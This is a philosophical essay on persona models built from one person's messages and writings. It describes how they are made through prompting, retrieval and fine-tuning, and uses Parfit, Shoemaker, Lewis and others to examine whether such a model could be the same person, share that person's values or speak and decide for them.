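# Whether a model trained on one person's data can inherit that person's values and authority

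## How a model is made from one person's data, and what it might inherit

A persona model is a language model adapted to answer as one particular person would. It is built from what that person, called the source person, has written or said, such as messages, emails, essays, interviews and questionnaire answers. Researchers also call such a system a digital twin, duplicate, replica or doppelgänger. In *Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension*, Iglesias, Earp and colleagues (2024) define a digital doppelgänger as a program that mimics someone's personality, style, decisions, moral judgments and recollections, as far as language can convey them. People have built these systems to stand in for survey respondents, chat with a celebrity's fans and let bereaved people talk to an imitation of someone who has died. Bioethicists have proposed using them to predict which treatment an unconscious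 patient would want.

Such uses raise three questions. Is the model in any sense a continuation of the person? Does it have the person's values? May it speak or consent for them? These questions are separate, though people may be inclined to answer yes to all three when a model sounds like the person. The way developers make these models helps to show why the questions are separate.

### From a general model to one person's voice

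A model of one person starts as a base model, which is a language model trained on a vast body of writing by very many people. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. The base model can write in almost any style and doesn't resemble any particular person. Developers then add one person's data through prompting, retrieval or fine-tuning, often using more than one of these methods.

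Prompting is the simplest method. The developer places a description of the person, or some of the person's own words, before the question. This leaves the model's weights unchanged, so deleting the prompt removes the persona. *InterviewSim* (Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2026) compared several prompts for public figures. One gave only the person's name, another added a Wikipedia biography, and others supplied up to 1,000 of the person's own interview answers. Given only the name, GPT-4.1 answered 85.9 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the interviews correctly, compared with 89.3 per cent when given the 1,000 answers. Well-known people already appear in the base model's training text, but private people mostly do not, so nearly everything particular about a private person has to come from data that somebody supplies.

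Years of private messages may be too long to fit in a prompt. Retrieval searches the stored passages for those closest to the current question and adds only those to the prompt. This does not change the model's parameters, as *MIRROR* (2026) states for its own retrieval set-up.

*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes one such build. The lead author collected 434,085 of his messages from six platforms, covering 2013 to 2024. He also took a 120-item personality test, described the quirks of his writing style and spent an hour writing a 2,400-word autobiography. Software split the old conversations into chunks of 500 tokens and indexed them by meaning. For each new chat message, the system retrieved the 50 chunks most similar to the conversation so far and combined them with the personality scores, style notes and autobiography in a prompt. The prompt was about 31,000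 tokens long, including about 25,000 tokens of old messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro processed it, with no changes to the model's weights to suit him.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights by continuing its training on the person's own text, which makes that person's words and turns of phrase more probable. In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this with 72,652 of one volunteer's private messages, covering about ten years. They used low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original weights and trains a small additional set, because retraining the whole model on the messages had made it much worse. After fine-tuning, the persona depends less on the prompt. In *Point of Order* (2025), which modelled speakers in civic deliberation, fine-tuned models kept a speaker's manner with a stripped-down prompt, while the other models needed detailed prompts.

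Fine-tuning and retrieval preserve different things about a person. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning contributed most to everyday chat, where tone and brevity count, while retrieval contributed more to questions of opinion and preference. When they asked about favourite films, the fine-tuned model gave a short reply about mysteries and science fiction in the volunteer's style. The version with retrieval alone named *The Lord of the Rings* from the message history but sounded less like the volunteer. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that an open model fine-tuned on interviews picked up how people talked but was less consistent with the facts about them than a model with the interviews in its prompt. The technique that makes a persona model sound most like someone may therefore not be the one that best preserves what they thought, which is a problem because listeners notice the voice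 first.

### What the base model supplies

A persona model can answer questions that the personal data doesn't cover, but those answers come from the base model. *PrivacySIM* (2026) includes an example in which GPT-5.4 had to answer questions about healthcare privacy as a user it was given no information about. The summary of its reasoning included a plan to "simulate a generic person with moderate privacy attitudes".

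When a model carries a real person's name, it is harder to spot what the base model has filled in. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises this objection to fine-tuned models that would predict patients' wishes. If a patient's records show a lot of Chinese takeaway and horror films, and the base model has learned some correlation between those habits and refusing life support, the model might predict that this patient would refuse. The prediction might even be right, but it wouldn't be based on anything the patient thought about life support. Because fine-tuning spreads the personal data through the weights, nobody reading the answer could easily tell.

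So far, personal data has not overridden the base model. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made a "digital twin" of each participant by giving a model that person's answers to more than 500 questions, then put new questions to both the participants and their twins. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers differed by an average of 0.252 from their own humans' answers, but by only 0.175 from those of the same model with no personal data. The researchers treat the base model as a statistical prior, meaning the guess one would make about anybody, and the personal data revised that guess too little. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had models fill in a personality questionnaire from people's social-media posts. They likewise found that predictions for people with very high or very low scores often stayed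 near the middle.

The base model can also supply knowledge that the person doesn't have. *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (2026) calls it "knowledge leakage" when facts that the described person could not know change the simulated answer. For example, a model of someone who never opened a medical book still uses weights trained partly on medical books.

Personal data also has gaps. In the archive used by Wellyanto and colleagues, the lead author had written only 38.9 per cent of the messages, and he removed sensitive conversations before use. That was considerate towards his friends, but it left out some of the most private parts of his life. People also write differently for different audiences. A complaint to a sister about a job may have little in common with a complaint to an employer about the same job. Coll, Lauer-Schmaltz and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the "Digital Me"*, allow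 for this by storing details of the person's social contacts, so that their system can adapt its style to whoever it is addressing. According to Marchegiani, fine-tuning tends to remove context such as who was listening, when the remark was made, and whether it was a joke. Developers could keep some of this context by labelling the text. Without labels, the model treats "never keep me alive like that" the same way whether the person said it during a film or to a doctor.

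### Being the same and being alike

Whether a persona model could be the person depends on what "same" means. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) illustrates two meanings with billiard balls. Two white balls that are exactly alike are qualitatively identical, but they are still two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is numerically identical because it is still the same ball. When people say that a man is not the same person since his accident, they ordinarily mean that his character has changed, though he is still numerically the same man.

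The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates the question of persistence (what it takes for someone to go on existing) from the question of characterisation (which properties someone takes to define them). A test of how well a model matches its source person measures likeness, which does not by itself show that the two are the same person. Still, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold that people persist through some psychological relation, so a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs and preferences in the right way. On this view, a persona model is at least worth considering as a continuation of its source person.

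Psychological connectedness consists of direct psychological links between a person at one time and a person at another. A memory is linked to the experience remembered, an intention to the later act that carries it out, and a belief or desire to the same belief or desire held later. Connectedness comes in degrees, and Parfit calls it strong when there are enough links. He doubts that anyone could say precisely how many are enough, but he stipulates that the links over a given day suffice if there are at least half as many as hold over a day in almost everyone's actual life.

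Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Parfit (1973) had earlier explained the idea using only memory. You may remember nothing of a day long ago, but if on every day since you remembered the day before, a chain of memory links you to that day.

A theory that builds identity out of psychology has to use continuity, a chain of strong connections from one day to the next, because numerical identity is transitive: if A is B, and B is C, then A is C. Strong connectedness isn't transitive, since you are strongly connected to yourself yesterday, and that self to the one the day before, but few direct links remain to yourself twenty years ago. Continuity doesn't guarantee similar opinions. A model trained on the letters a woman wrote at thirty may repeat more of her opinions at thirty than she would at seventy, even though she is the one who lived through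 the years in between.

### What it is to have someone's values

The claim that a model has a person's values can mean that it repeats what she said. If she wrote that she would never eat meat, the model generates the same statement. Here the model adds little to the record, because a search of her letters would have found the sentence.

It can also mean that the model predicts what she would choose, including in cases she never discussed. By this standard, the model's answer only has to match hers, however the model reaches it. Marchegiani therefore argues that a model that predicts patients' wishes should be accurate and should also base its answer on evidence from the patient's own life, rather than on what similar people tend to want. The takeaway-and-horror-films prediction could be accurate, but it would fail the second requirement.

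In the most demanding sense, a model inherits a value only if the value itself guides its answers in new cases. Suppose a man who values his independence has refused a home help and a stairlift, and someone now offers him a wheelchair. A model that has learned only the pattern of refusals will refuse again. But the wheelchair would get him out of the house, so his independence is a reason to accept it. One can test whether the value guides the model by changing the facts that made the value relevant and seeing whether the model's answer changes as the man's would.

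The bioethicists Starke and Jox have argued that a language model could not understand and apply the personal reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, reply that this depends on what counts as understanding. They concede that language models probably lack a subjective grasp of how things fit together, but many theorists don't require one for understanding. The weaker standard seems enough for guidance, which concerns what the model's answers respond to and leaves open whether the model cares about anything.

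Iglesias and colleagues give an example of how a model could carry out a person's intentions without caring about them. A novelist with Alzheimer's disease fine-tunes a model on her past work and the first 80 per cent of her last book, gives it a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run it after her death. They say the model has no intentions, but if it produces an ending she would have endorsed, her intentions for the book have largely been realised. That seems right, although much of the guidance comes from her outline. Without it, the model would have to base the ending on her habits as a writer, and it would be less clear whose ending it was.

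### Evidence, spokesperson, decision-maker

Whether a model may act for someone depends on its job. It might only provide evidence of the person's view for somebody else to weigh. Marchegiani proposes a tool that finds a patient's relevant statements and shows them word for word, with date and source, leaving relatives and clinicians to decide. Earp and colleagues want a model that generates a prediction, which is riskier evidence. They too present it as support for the people deciding.

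As a spokesperson, the model issues statements that others take as the person's own, so a mistake makes the person appear to have said something they didn't. Wellyanto and colleagues distinguish tools "customized for you" from agents that "replicate you", and imagine an agent of the second kind answering your email without the recipients knowing.

When the model is the decision-maker, its output accepts the contract or refuses the operation without anyone checking for a bad answer first. However good the model's output is as evidence, treating it as a decision requires a further premise. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* makes this point about substituted judgment, the standard by which a surrogate decides as the patient would have decided. The standard combines a factual question (what would this patient have chosen?) with a moral claim (that is what we ought to do). A perfect prediction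 would answer the factual question but have no bearing on whether the moral claim is true.

An invented case shows how the answers about identity, values and authority can differ. Ines, a retired bookkeeper, has a persona model made from forty years of her letters. Asked about charities, it repeats judgments she has put in writing, predicts her choices among charities she has never discussed, and rejects one for a reason she recognises as her own. She has given it written permission to answer letters from old colleagues and has forbidden it to touch her money. It is hard to maintain that the model is Ines when she is there reading its replies. It does have her values about charity, in every sense described so far. It may write to her old colleagues, but it may not send £500 to the charity she would have picked. If an illness later changes her mind about charity, she is still Ines, while the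 model has the values she used to have. It may go on answering the letters until she tells it to stop.

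## The view that psychological continuity could make the model the same person

Nobody is likely to mistake the model that answers Ines's letters for Ines. But an argument that goes back to the seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke implies that a far better model, trained on a far richer record of her life than forty years of letters, could be numerically the same person as she was. Many philosophers accept at least the argument's early steps.

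### Locke and the charge of circularity

Locke defines a person as a thinking being that can "consider itself as itself, the same thinking thing, in different times and places". Shoemaker's *Persons and Their Pasts* (1970) quotes this definition and defends the importance it gives to memory. *The Memory Criterion and the Problem of Backward Causation* starts from Locke's claim that as far as someone's consciousness extends back to a past action, "so far reaches the identity of that person". Philosophers usually take this to mean that you are whoever did and felt the things you can remember doing and feeling. This has the awkward result that none of us was ever an infant, since we can't remember infancy. But Locke's definition doesn't mention the body, so it leaves open whether a person could continue without one.

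Bishop Joseph Butler objected that the account was circular. If a woman seems to remember giving a speech that her sister gave, we say she doesn't really remember giving it, because she isn't the one who gave it. So we can't count an apparent memory as real until we know that the person who has it is the person who was there, which is what memory was supposed to explain. Shoemaker compares this to defining "red" by saying that if someone knows a thing is red, then it is red. According to the lecture notes *Circularity objection* (1999), Locke can reply either by denying that the circularity does any harm or by describing memory without referring to persons.

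Shoemaker takes the second way, using what he calls quasi-memory. You quasi-remember an event if your knowledge of it matches an experience somebody had at the time and came from that experience in the way ordinary memories do. The experience may have been someone else's, and ordinary memory is the special case in which it was your own. Shoemaker then links mental states into chains. A later state connects directly to an earlier one if it contains a quasi-memory of what the earlier one registered, and two states can also connect indirectly through others. Because these definitions don't mention who anybody is, an account of identity can use them without being circular. On this account, if an unbranched chain connects you to the person who gave the speech, then you gave the speech.

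The objection has come back in other forms. John McDowell argued that these newer accounts are open to it too, and *Memory, Quasi-Memory, and Pseudo-Quasi-Memory* (2009) replies to him. Marya Schechtman grants that some memories could pass from one person to another, but not the autobiographical ones that a theory of identity relies on. *Further thoughts on memory* replies that she underrates the empirical evidence for quasi-memory. A persona model runs into difficulties before this dispute arises, because of how it acquires anything that looks like a memory.

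### Which causes will do

*Causal Conditions for Continuity* (2014) assumes that survival consists in psychological facts, but people who agree on this may still disagree about how those facts must come about. In Shoemaker's example, surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The patient who wakes up, "Brownson", has Brown's character and claims to remember Brown's life. Most people would call him Brown, but likeness alone can't make him Brown, because a good enough actor could make the same claims. Shoemaker's answer is that Brownson's memories and character depend on Brown's. If Brown's life had gone differently, Brownson would now seem to remember different things, and if Brown had developed another character, Brownson would have that one.

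Brownson has Brown's brain, but Parfit imagines a case in which the brain is lost too. You press a button, and a machine on Earth records the exact state of all your cells while destroying your brain and body. It radios the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica out of new matter. The replica seems to remember pressing the button. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives such a trip, and 31 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, those figures were 67 and 22 per cent.

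Parfit distinguishes three versions of the psychological theory by the cause they require. The narrow version requires mental states to carry over by their normal cause, the continued existence of enough of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause. If a reliable machine teletransports a traveller to Mars, the traveller dies on the narrow version and survives on the other two. If the machine usually fails but happens to work this time, the traveller survives only on the widest version. Parfit supports the widest version by pointing out that an unreliable medical treatment still cures the patients on whom it works. Critics reply that a theory this permissive is no longer about whether the same person persists. Parfit came to think that when the right kind of continuity has an abnormal cause, the question of whether the resulting person is you has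 no answer.

A persona model fails the narrow test, as any replica on Mars would. The wide test is harder to apply, because training is reliable about some things and not about others. If Ines had written that she loathed her employer, a model trained on her letters would probably have reported loathing. To that extent the model depends on her as Brownson depends on Brown. But training can't be reliable about something that left no mark on the record. If she loathed him and told nobody, the model would be exactly the same as if she hadn't loathed him and had written the same letters.

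Even the widest test requires that one of Ines's psychological states caused the matching state in the model. If the base model fills a gap in the letters with a correct guess that she was afraid of dogs, her fear had no part in producing the guess, so the match is a coincidence and nothing has carried over from her.

A detailed enough brain scan would record the states that produced everything Ines said, along with many that never led her to say anything. A text archive contains only some of what those states produced, each piece written with a particular reader in mind, and people with quite different private thoughts could have written the same letters.

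Two of Shoemaker's points count against the archive as a source of memory. He excludes from quasi-memory anything a person infers from present evidence such as diaries and photographs, and a model that retrieves passages from Ines's letters is close to someone reading her diary. A fine-tuned model is a better candidate, because it can answer without looking anything up. But Shoemaker also considers someone who tells a friend about an event, forgets it, and later hears the story back from the friend. That person's knowledge derives from the original experience but isn't a memory of it. Training on letters is much the same, because the model learns from Ines's account of the event. A defender can say that fine-tuning also picks up habits of judgement and expression, and that character, like memory, counts towards continuity. That seems a fair reply about character, but it doesn't show that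 the model has her memories.

Another question is how much of the resulting mind comes from Ines. Shoemaker imagines that blood stores memories, so that a transfusion gives you a few of the donor's. He thinks you would still be you, because the donor's memories would be a small tributary of a river that was mostly yours. If they outnumbered your own, they would be the main stream. A persona model combines one person's letters with a vast body of text by other people. A defender could reply that Shoemaker's comparison is with "any given tributary", and that perhaps no other single writer contributes as much as Ines. Still, the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested suggest that personal data is not yet the main influence on such models.

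### Rebuilding a person from records

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers takes seriously the idea that records might be enough to reconstruct a person, which he calls reconstructive uploading. The records might include brain scans, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings and other people's memories of them. He thinks a superintelligence could infer a lot from these records, because the general structure of human beings limits the possibilities. In principle it might build something close to a functional isomorph of the person, a system with the same pattern of causal organisation.

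Chalmers leaves open whether a reconstructed person would be the same person as the original. On the optimistic view, rebuilding Einstein would be like waking him from a long coma. On the pessimistic view, at best a copy of Einstein would survive. Chalmers also considers twins whose scans are identical. A system built from one scan would be just like a system built from the other, so it isn't easy to see how the choice of file could make it a different person. One possible answer is that the system's causal history runs back to only one twin, but Chalmers doesn't find this wholly satisfying. His own strategy is to keep writing about uploading, in the hope that our successors will reconstruct him.

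He is more confident about gradual uploading. Suppose that each month silicon circuits replace 1 per cent of a man's brain, and that he stays conscious throughout. After 100 months no brain tissue is left, but it is hard to name the month in which he died. This is a strong argument that a person need not be made of living cells. It gives less support to the idea that a persona model could be the same person, because each circuit does the job of the tissue it replaces, while no part of a language model does the job of a part of Ines's brain. Training has adjusted the whole model to produce text like hers, which is far short of a functional isomorph.

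*Survival as a Digital Ghost* (Steinhart 2007) describes something much nearer to a persona model. Its "digital ghost" consists of a diary, which is a dated database of everything recorded about a life, and an animator, a program that tries to reconstruct the person's point of view on any chosen day. The animator might start from a generic psychological model and tune it with the diary, much as developers now fine-tune a base model. Steinhart wants the ghost to forget what the person would have forgotten, so a ghost set to age seventy should ignore most of what the diary holds about childhood. Ideally, it would pass a "personalized Turing test", in which a friend or relative exchanges typed messages with it and takes it for the person.

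Steinhart writes that you can survive as such a ghost, but he also writes that you can survive in diaries and photographs, so he can't always mean numerical identity. The ghost he imagines for 2056 is a stronger candidate for being the same person, because it is conscious and implanted electrodes supply data for a new model of the brain every day. By that stage, though, the diary has become a series of brain scans. Even then, Steinhart finds persistence less interesting than "personal presence", and he allows that a sufficiently realistic ghost might be a new person with rights of its own.

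Alexey Turchin has tried to put the idea into practice. In *Digital Immortality*, Turchin (2018) expected a future superintelligence to reconstruct people from the traces they leave, and counted this as a kind of immortality only if identity turned out to be "copy-friendly". In *Sideloading*, Turchin and Sitelew (2024) use existing language models instead. They write a book-length prompt of facts about a living person and repeatedly improve it using that person's feedback. They call this sideloading and describe it as the only immortality technology that works as of 2024. In a shorter version of the paper, Turchin makes a weaker claim, limiting himself to "informational" identity, setting aside inner experience, and saying that a sideload is not a copy, an upload or digital immortality.

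Feedback improves the causal link. Each time the person corrects an answer, the model comes to depend on something the existing records may have lacked. But a person who gives feedback is still alive, so there are two candidates for being that person, the human and the model.

### Two candidates at once

A persona model and its source person can appear at the same event. In *Persons and their Digital Replicas*, Karpus and Strasser (2025) describe DigiDan, a version of GPT-3 that researchers, including Strasser, fine-tuned on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings with his consent. A conference talk in Berlin featured both DigiDan and an interview with Dennett. Dennett died shortly afterwards, and the researchers deleted DigiDan, as they had agreed with him.

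Campbell, Liu and Nyholm base an objection on this kind of overlap in *Can Chatbots Preserve Our Relationships with the Dead?* Developers often make a chatbot of someone who is still living. If the chatbot were that person, they would be both two persons and one person, which is incoherent. In DigiDan's case, transitivity would make the man in the interview identical to the software, although he could be thirsty when it wasn't.

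Someone might answer that the model becomes the person only when the person dies. Campbell and colleagues accept that this is coherent, but they call it ad hoc. The chatbot may have the same data and algorithms the day before the death and the day after, yet it would have become somebody only because of an event outside it. Campbell and colleagues see little reason to believe in this "becoming" unless a defender can make it intelligible.

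A model made after Ines's death never exists alongside her, but it can still be duplicated. Anyone who has the weights can run them on two machines. If one copy talks to Ines's son and the other to her daughter, the copies will soon have different conversations to draw on, and neither will have a better claim to be Ines.

One reply uses Shoemaker's condition that the chain of psychological continuity must not branch. He presents unbranched continuity as sufficient for identity, but a defender would have to make it necessary as well to keep the model from being Ines during her lifetime. That requirement excludes too much. If training really carried her mental life forward, her chain branched on the day of the training, and from then on nobody would be Ines, including the woman who sent off the letters. The model would not become Ines after her death either, since the chain would still have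 branched. Only a single model made after she died could meet the requirement, and a second copy would disqualify it.

**The closest continuer.** A more natural response is that the two branches aren't equal, because one of them runs through a living brain. Under Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a person continues as whichever later being is most closely continuous with her, provided that it is close enough and that nothing else ties with it. While Ines lives, she is far more closely continuous with her earlier self than any model is. After her death, the model may be the closest continuer left. This change isn't arbitrary, because the same rule applies before and after her death, and only the candidates differ.

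The drawback is that who somebody is can depend on events elsewhere. Campbell and colleagues discuss *Swan Song*, a 2021 film in which a dying man, Cameron, lets a clone with all his memories secretly take his place at home. They grant that if Cameron dies soon afterwards, it may be tempting to think that the clone continues him. They then alter the story so that a new treatment cures Cameron and he lives out a full lifespan in isolation from his family. The clone's life at home is the same in both versions, but in the second it is much harder to deny that there are two men.

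Igor Kiriluk, who organised Moscow's first effective altruism meetup, died in September 2022, and his brain is cryopreserved. *Recreation of EA-Pioneer Igor Kiriluk* describes a sideload of him that an acquaintance built in 2026. The model and the living man never overlapped, but if anyone ever managed to revive his brain, the man who woke up would be the closer continuer, and the model would lose whatever claim it had to be Kiriluk. That claim already looks weak. The closest continuer must also be close enough to the original to count as the same person, and for some people the closest thing left is a diary. The model needs correcting by hand every day, often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished PhD.

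Ranking the candidates also leaves a logical problem. The program that runs after Ines's death may be a fair continuer of Ines, but it is a nearly perfect continuer of the program that ran the day before she died. If it is numerically the same thing as that earlier program, and the earlier program wasn't Ines, then it can't be Ines now. A defender has to distinguish the person from the program and say that the program now sustains her as her brain used to. This position is consistent, but it means that her mental life moved into the program on a day when nothing in the program changed, which Campbell and colleagues found mysterious.

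**Overlapping persons.** David Lewis's theory needs no special rule about death. *Survival and Identity* (1976) treats a person as a series of brief person-stages, joined to one another by psychological continuity and connectedness. The series must be as large as it can be. When one stage leads to two separate later series, there are two persons who share their early stages. Gilmore's *Homunculi are people too!* compares them to two roads that share a stretch before a fork, and notes that this result follows from Lewis's definition of a person rather than from a stipulation made to deal with awkward cases.

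On this account, if the model is continuous with Ines in the right way, two people sharing one body wrote her early letters. One dies and the other continues as software. They were never identical, so the duplication objection doesn't reveal a contradiction, and the survivor did write the letters. Sider explains in *All the World's a Stage* that Lewis wanted to reconcile the idea that continuity is what matters in survival with the ordinary idea that identity is what matters. Parfit instead gave up the claim about identity.

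Parfit also objected that on Lewis's account the wrong person survives, which is no comfort to the one who dies. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replies with a case from a novel by Justin Leiber. From time to time technicians record your mind, and if you have a fatal accident they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. Before the recording, two people share every thought, so neither can wish for their own survival in particular. They can wish that both survive or, more weakly, that at least one does, and the recording satisfies the weaker wish. Lewis thinks anyone who would be fairly content with the scheme must mainly have that weaker wish.

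Lewis's way of counting people is strange, since the number of people writing a letter today depends on how many models somebody trains next year. But applying his view to a persona model raises a more specific problem. The technicians in Leiber's story record a whole mind at one moment, and the copy and the original diverge from there. An archive of letters doesn't capture a whole mind at any one moment. The model takes one opinion from Ines at thirty, another from Ines at fifty-five, and a turn of phrase she used for a single summer, and it may not be strongly connected to her at any of those times. If it isn't, there is no point at which the model branches off from her, and by Lewis's definition its stages are not part of a person who was once Ines.

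### What a model would need

The view therefore requires the model to be strongly connected, by Parfit's measure, to its source person at some particular time. The direct links that hold over an ordinary day include large convictions, but also what Ines meant to buy that afternoon, where she had left her keys and what she thought of the neighbour's new fence. Few people write such details down. The links would also have to depend on what she actually thought, so that even a change of mind she mentioned to nobody would have affected the model. A sufficiently detailed brain scan might achieve this, but letters can't, and more of them would narrow the gap without closing it. The view also assumes that a model can have mental states, which many philosophers deny.

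The continuity would then have to last from one conversation to the next. A model with fixed weights and no store of its past conversations starts each one from the same place, so each is a separate, short branch from the same record. To continue Ines, the model would need to remember what it said yesterday, form intentions and carry them out later, and let experience change its opinions, as experience changed hers. After some years, its opinions might differ from those in her letters.

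## The view that survival is a matter of degree

Whether a model could be the same person as Ines is a question about personal identity. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that some questions of this kind have no answer, and that even when they have one, it isn't what we should care about. He thinks we should care about Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, continuity or both, with the right kind of cause. Because connectedness comes in degrees, a persona model that isn't Ines might still carry some of what matters in survival. We can then ask how much it carries, and whether that amount entitles it to anything.

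### No further fact

Parfit's view, which he calls reductionism, is that a person's existence consists in the existence of a brain and body and a series of connected physical and mental events, such as acts, thoughts and experiences. Once you know all of those facts, there is no further fact to discover about whether someone has survived. Parfit compares persons with nations. France exists, but its existence just involves its citizens living together in certain ways on its territory. People who reject reductionism often think of themselves as something separate from their brains, bodies and experiences, such as a soul. Reductionists can believe that thoughts are not physical events and still hold that a life is only a set of connected events.

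Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start a club with the same name and rules. The old rules might include a procedure for reconvening the club. If neither the rules nor the law settles whether this is the same club, the question has no answer, even though we know everything that happened. Parfit calls such a question empty, because "the same club" and "a new club just like it" are two descriptions of one outcome.

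Most people can accept this about clubs but not about themselves. Parfit imagines a range of operations he calls the Combined Spectrum. At one end, surgeons leave him as he is. Further along, they replace more and more of his cells with cells modelled on those of Greta Garbo at thirty, so the patient wakes up with fewer of his memories and more of hers. At the far end, they destroy him and build a replica of Garbo, who clearly isn't him. If "Would that person be me?" always has an answer, then somewhere in this range a few cells and one small psychological change determine whether he survives, and nobody could ever find out where. Parfit finds it easier to believe that the question is empty in the middle of the range.

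Someone who believes in souls can say that the soul leaves at a definite point. Parfit replies that this could have been true, and that we might have had evidence for it, such as surgeons finding that patients stayed psychologically unchanged up to some critical operation and then abruptly became someone else. But we have no such evidence, and good reason to think that memories and character depend on the brain and can survive in part. Parfit (1987) makes a similar point about replacing your cells with exact duplicates. If surgeons replaced half of your cells, or nine-tenths, a reductionist would say that "it would be me" and "it would be someone just like me" describe the same outcome.

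### Why identity isn't what matters

Even if a question about identity is empty, identity could still be important. To show that identity isn't what matters, Parfit needs cases in which someone loses it and keeps everything worth having. *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters* begins with a sequel to the trip to Mars. Parfit imagines that, after years of safe travel by teletransporter, he presses the button and stays where he is. A new scanner has sent his blueprint without destroying his body, but it has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. On a screen he talks to his replica on Mars, who promises to care for his wife and children and to finish his book. They are clearly two people, since when one pinches himself the other feels nothing. Parfit thinks the prospect of the man on Earth is about as good as ordinary survival, though it is natural to think it almost as bad as ordinary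 death.

Few readers will agree at this point. Parfit's main argument comes from another case, which he builds up in steps. Suppose that Parfit's body is dying, and so is his twin's brain. If surgeons put his brain into his twin's body, he would survive, as people do when they receive a new heart. People have also survived strokes that disabled one hemisphere of the brain. So he would survive if surgeons transplanted one hemisphere and destroyed the other. Now suppose that he is one of triplets, and surgeons put one hemisphere into each brother's body. Two patients wake up with his character, and both seem to remember his life.

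Parfit can't comfortably say that he is both of the resulting people, because they could live on opposite sides of the world, forget each other's faces and one day play tennis as strangers. Nor can he say that he is one of them, because there is no reason to choose one over the other. If he is neither, we have to answer his question, "How could a double success be a failure?", since either operation alone would have saved him.

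He concludes that the best description is that he is neither patient, since one person can't be identical to two. (The duplication objection to persona models relies on the same point.) But his relation to each patient is exactly what it would have been if the other transplant had failed, and that relation would have contained everything needed for survival. He expresses personal identity as PI = R + U, where U, or uniqueness, means that R holds between him and only one future person. Division removes U and leaves R. In a variation, the hospital takes the two halves of his brain to different wings. If someone drops one half on a concrete floor, he wakes up in his brother Jack's body. If nobody drops it, he wakes up in neither body, but it would be strange for him to hope that somebody does.

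The philosopher Anthony Brueckner objected that Parfit had assumed part of what he was trying to prove, that R is what matters. In *The Indeterminacy of Identity* (1993), Parfit replies that he starts from the single transplant, where on any plausible view the patient would be him, and adds only that the relation is intrinsically the same in the double transplant. A critic can still insist that uniqueness matters for its own sake, and Parfit grants that it may matter a little. The woman he loves couldn't give each patient her undivided attention, and both patients would want to write the same book. These drawbacks seem real, but they come from having two lives instead of one, and it is hard to see how they could amount to death.

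Surgeons have divided consciousness, though Parfit admits they are unlikely ever to divide the lower brain successfully. To treat severe epilepsy, they cut the fibres joining the hemispheres in a few patients. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests that followed, a patient looks at a screen that is red on the left and blue on the right. When asked to name the only colour visible, the patient writes "red" with one hand and "blue" with the other. So one stream of experience can become two, each continuous with what came before.

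Division also raises a different kind of empty question from the one in the Garbo case. In the middle of that spectrum, any answer to "Would that be me?" would be arbitrary. After division, "neither" is the best answer, but the question is still empty because the rival answers don't describe different possibilities.

Parfit also thinks that what matters in survival doesn't need its normal cause. If artificial eyes gave a blind person the same visual experiences as natural eyes would, we could argue about whether that person really saw, but what they had would be just as good as seeing. So on his view, coming from a training run doesn't count against a persona model.

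### Counting the links

The replicas in these cases have all of someone's psychology, whereas a persona model has at best a small part of it. Parfit calls the view that half the usual connectedness would be half as good as survival "too crude", because it also matters which features survive and what the person thinks of them. He would be happy for a hypnotist to rid him of his laziness, his fear of flying and his nicotine addiction, although each loss would reduce his connectedness to his past self.

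He makes the opposite point with a case of fusion, in which two people become one. He imagines that only the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner give his life meaning, and that he is about to fuse with a Conservative who hates Wagner. Their opposed convictions would cancel out and leave "a tone-deaf floating voter". Parfit thinks this might be nearly as bad as death, even if many lesser traits survived. A persona model could lose a person's convictions in a similar way, because the base model's tendencies can pull strong opinions towards the middle. A woman with fierce convictions might care very little that such a model still shared her taste in food.

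Another of Parfit's cases helps to show which links are worth counting. He imagines people who reproduce by dividing, as amoebae do. Quinquagesima, a distant descendant of Eve, the first of these people, has inherited from her the ability to speak, perhaps the ability to swim, and the knowledge that her people divide. But nearly everybody in this community has those things. Quinquagesima has inherited nothing that made Eve different from the others, so Parfit says there is no "distinctive" connectedness between them. A persona model of Ines also speaks good English and knows that Paris is in France, but these links aren't distinctive, and they come from the base model rather than from her. Counting every belief that Ines and the model share would give an enormous total that revealed almost nothing about her.

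### Slivers of a person

Parfit held that what matters in survival comes in degrees. Karpus and Strasser go further and suggest that a person's continued existence does too. They use "personhood" for whatever Relation R preserves, and "sliver" for a small amount of it, which includes some of what makes someone who they are but not enough to continue the person.

They imagine a "fully-fledged" replica that keeps all of a person's psychology, perhaps including the capacity for conscious experience. They consider this as far off as teletransportation. They also describe a less ambitious "zombie" replica, which has no experiences but speaks and acts in ways that depend on the person's beliefs, preferences and outlook. Their example is an advanced chatbot that represents someone in conversation.

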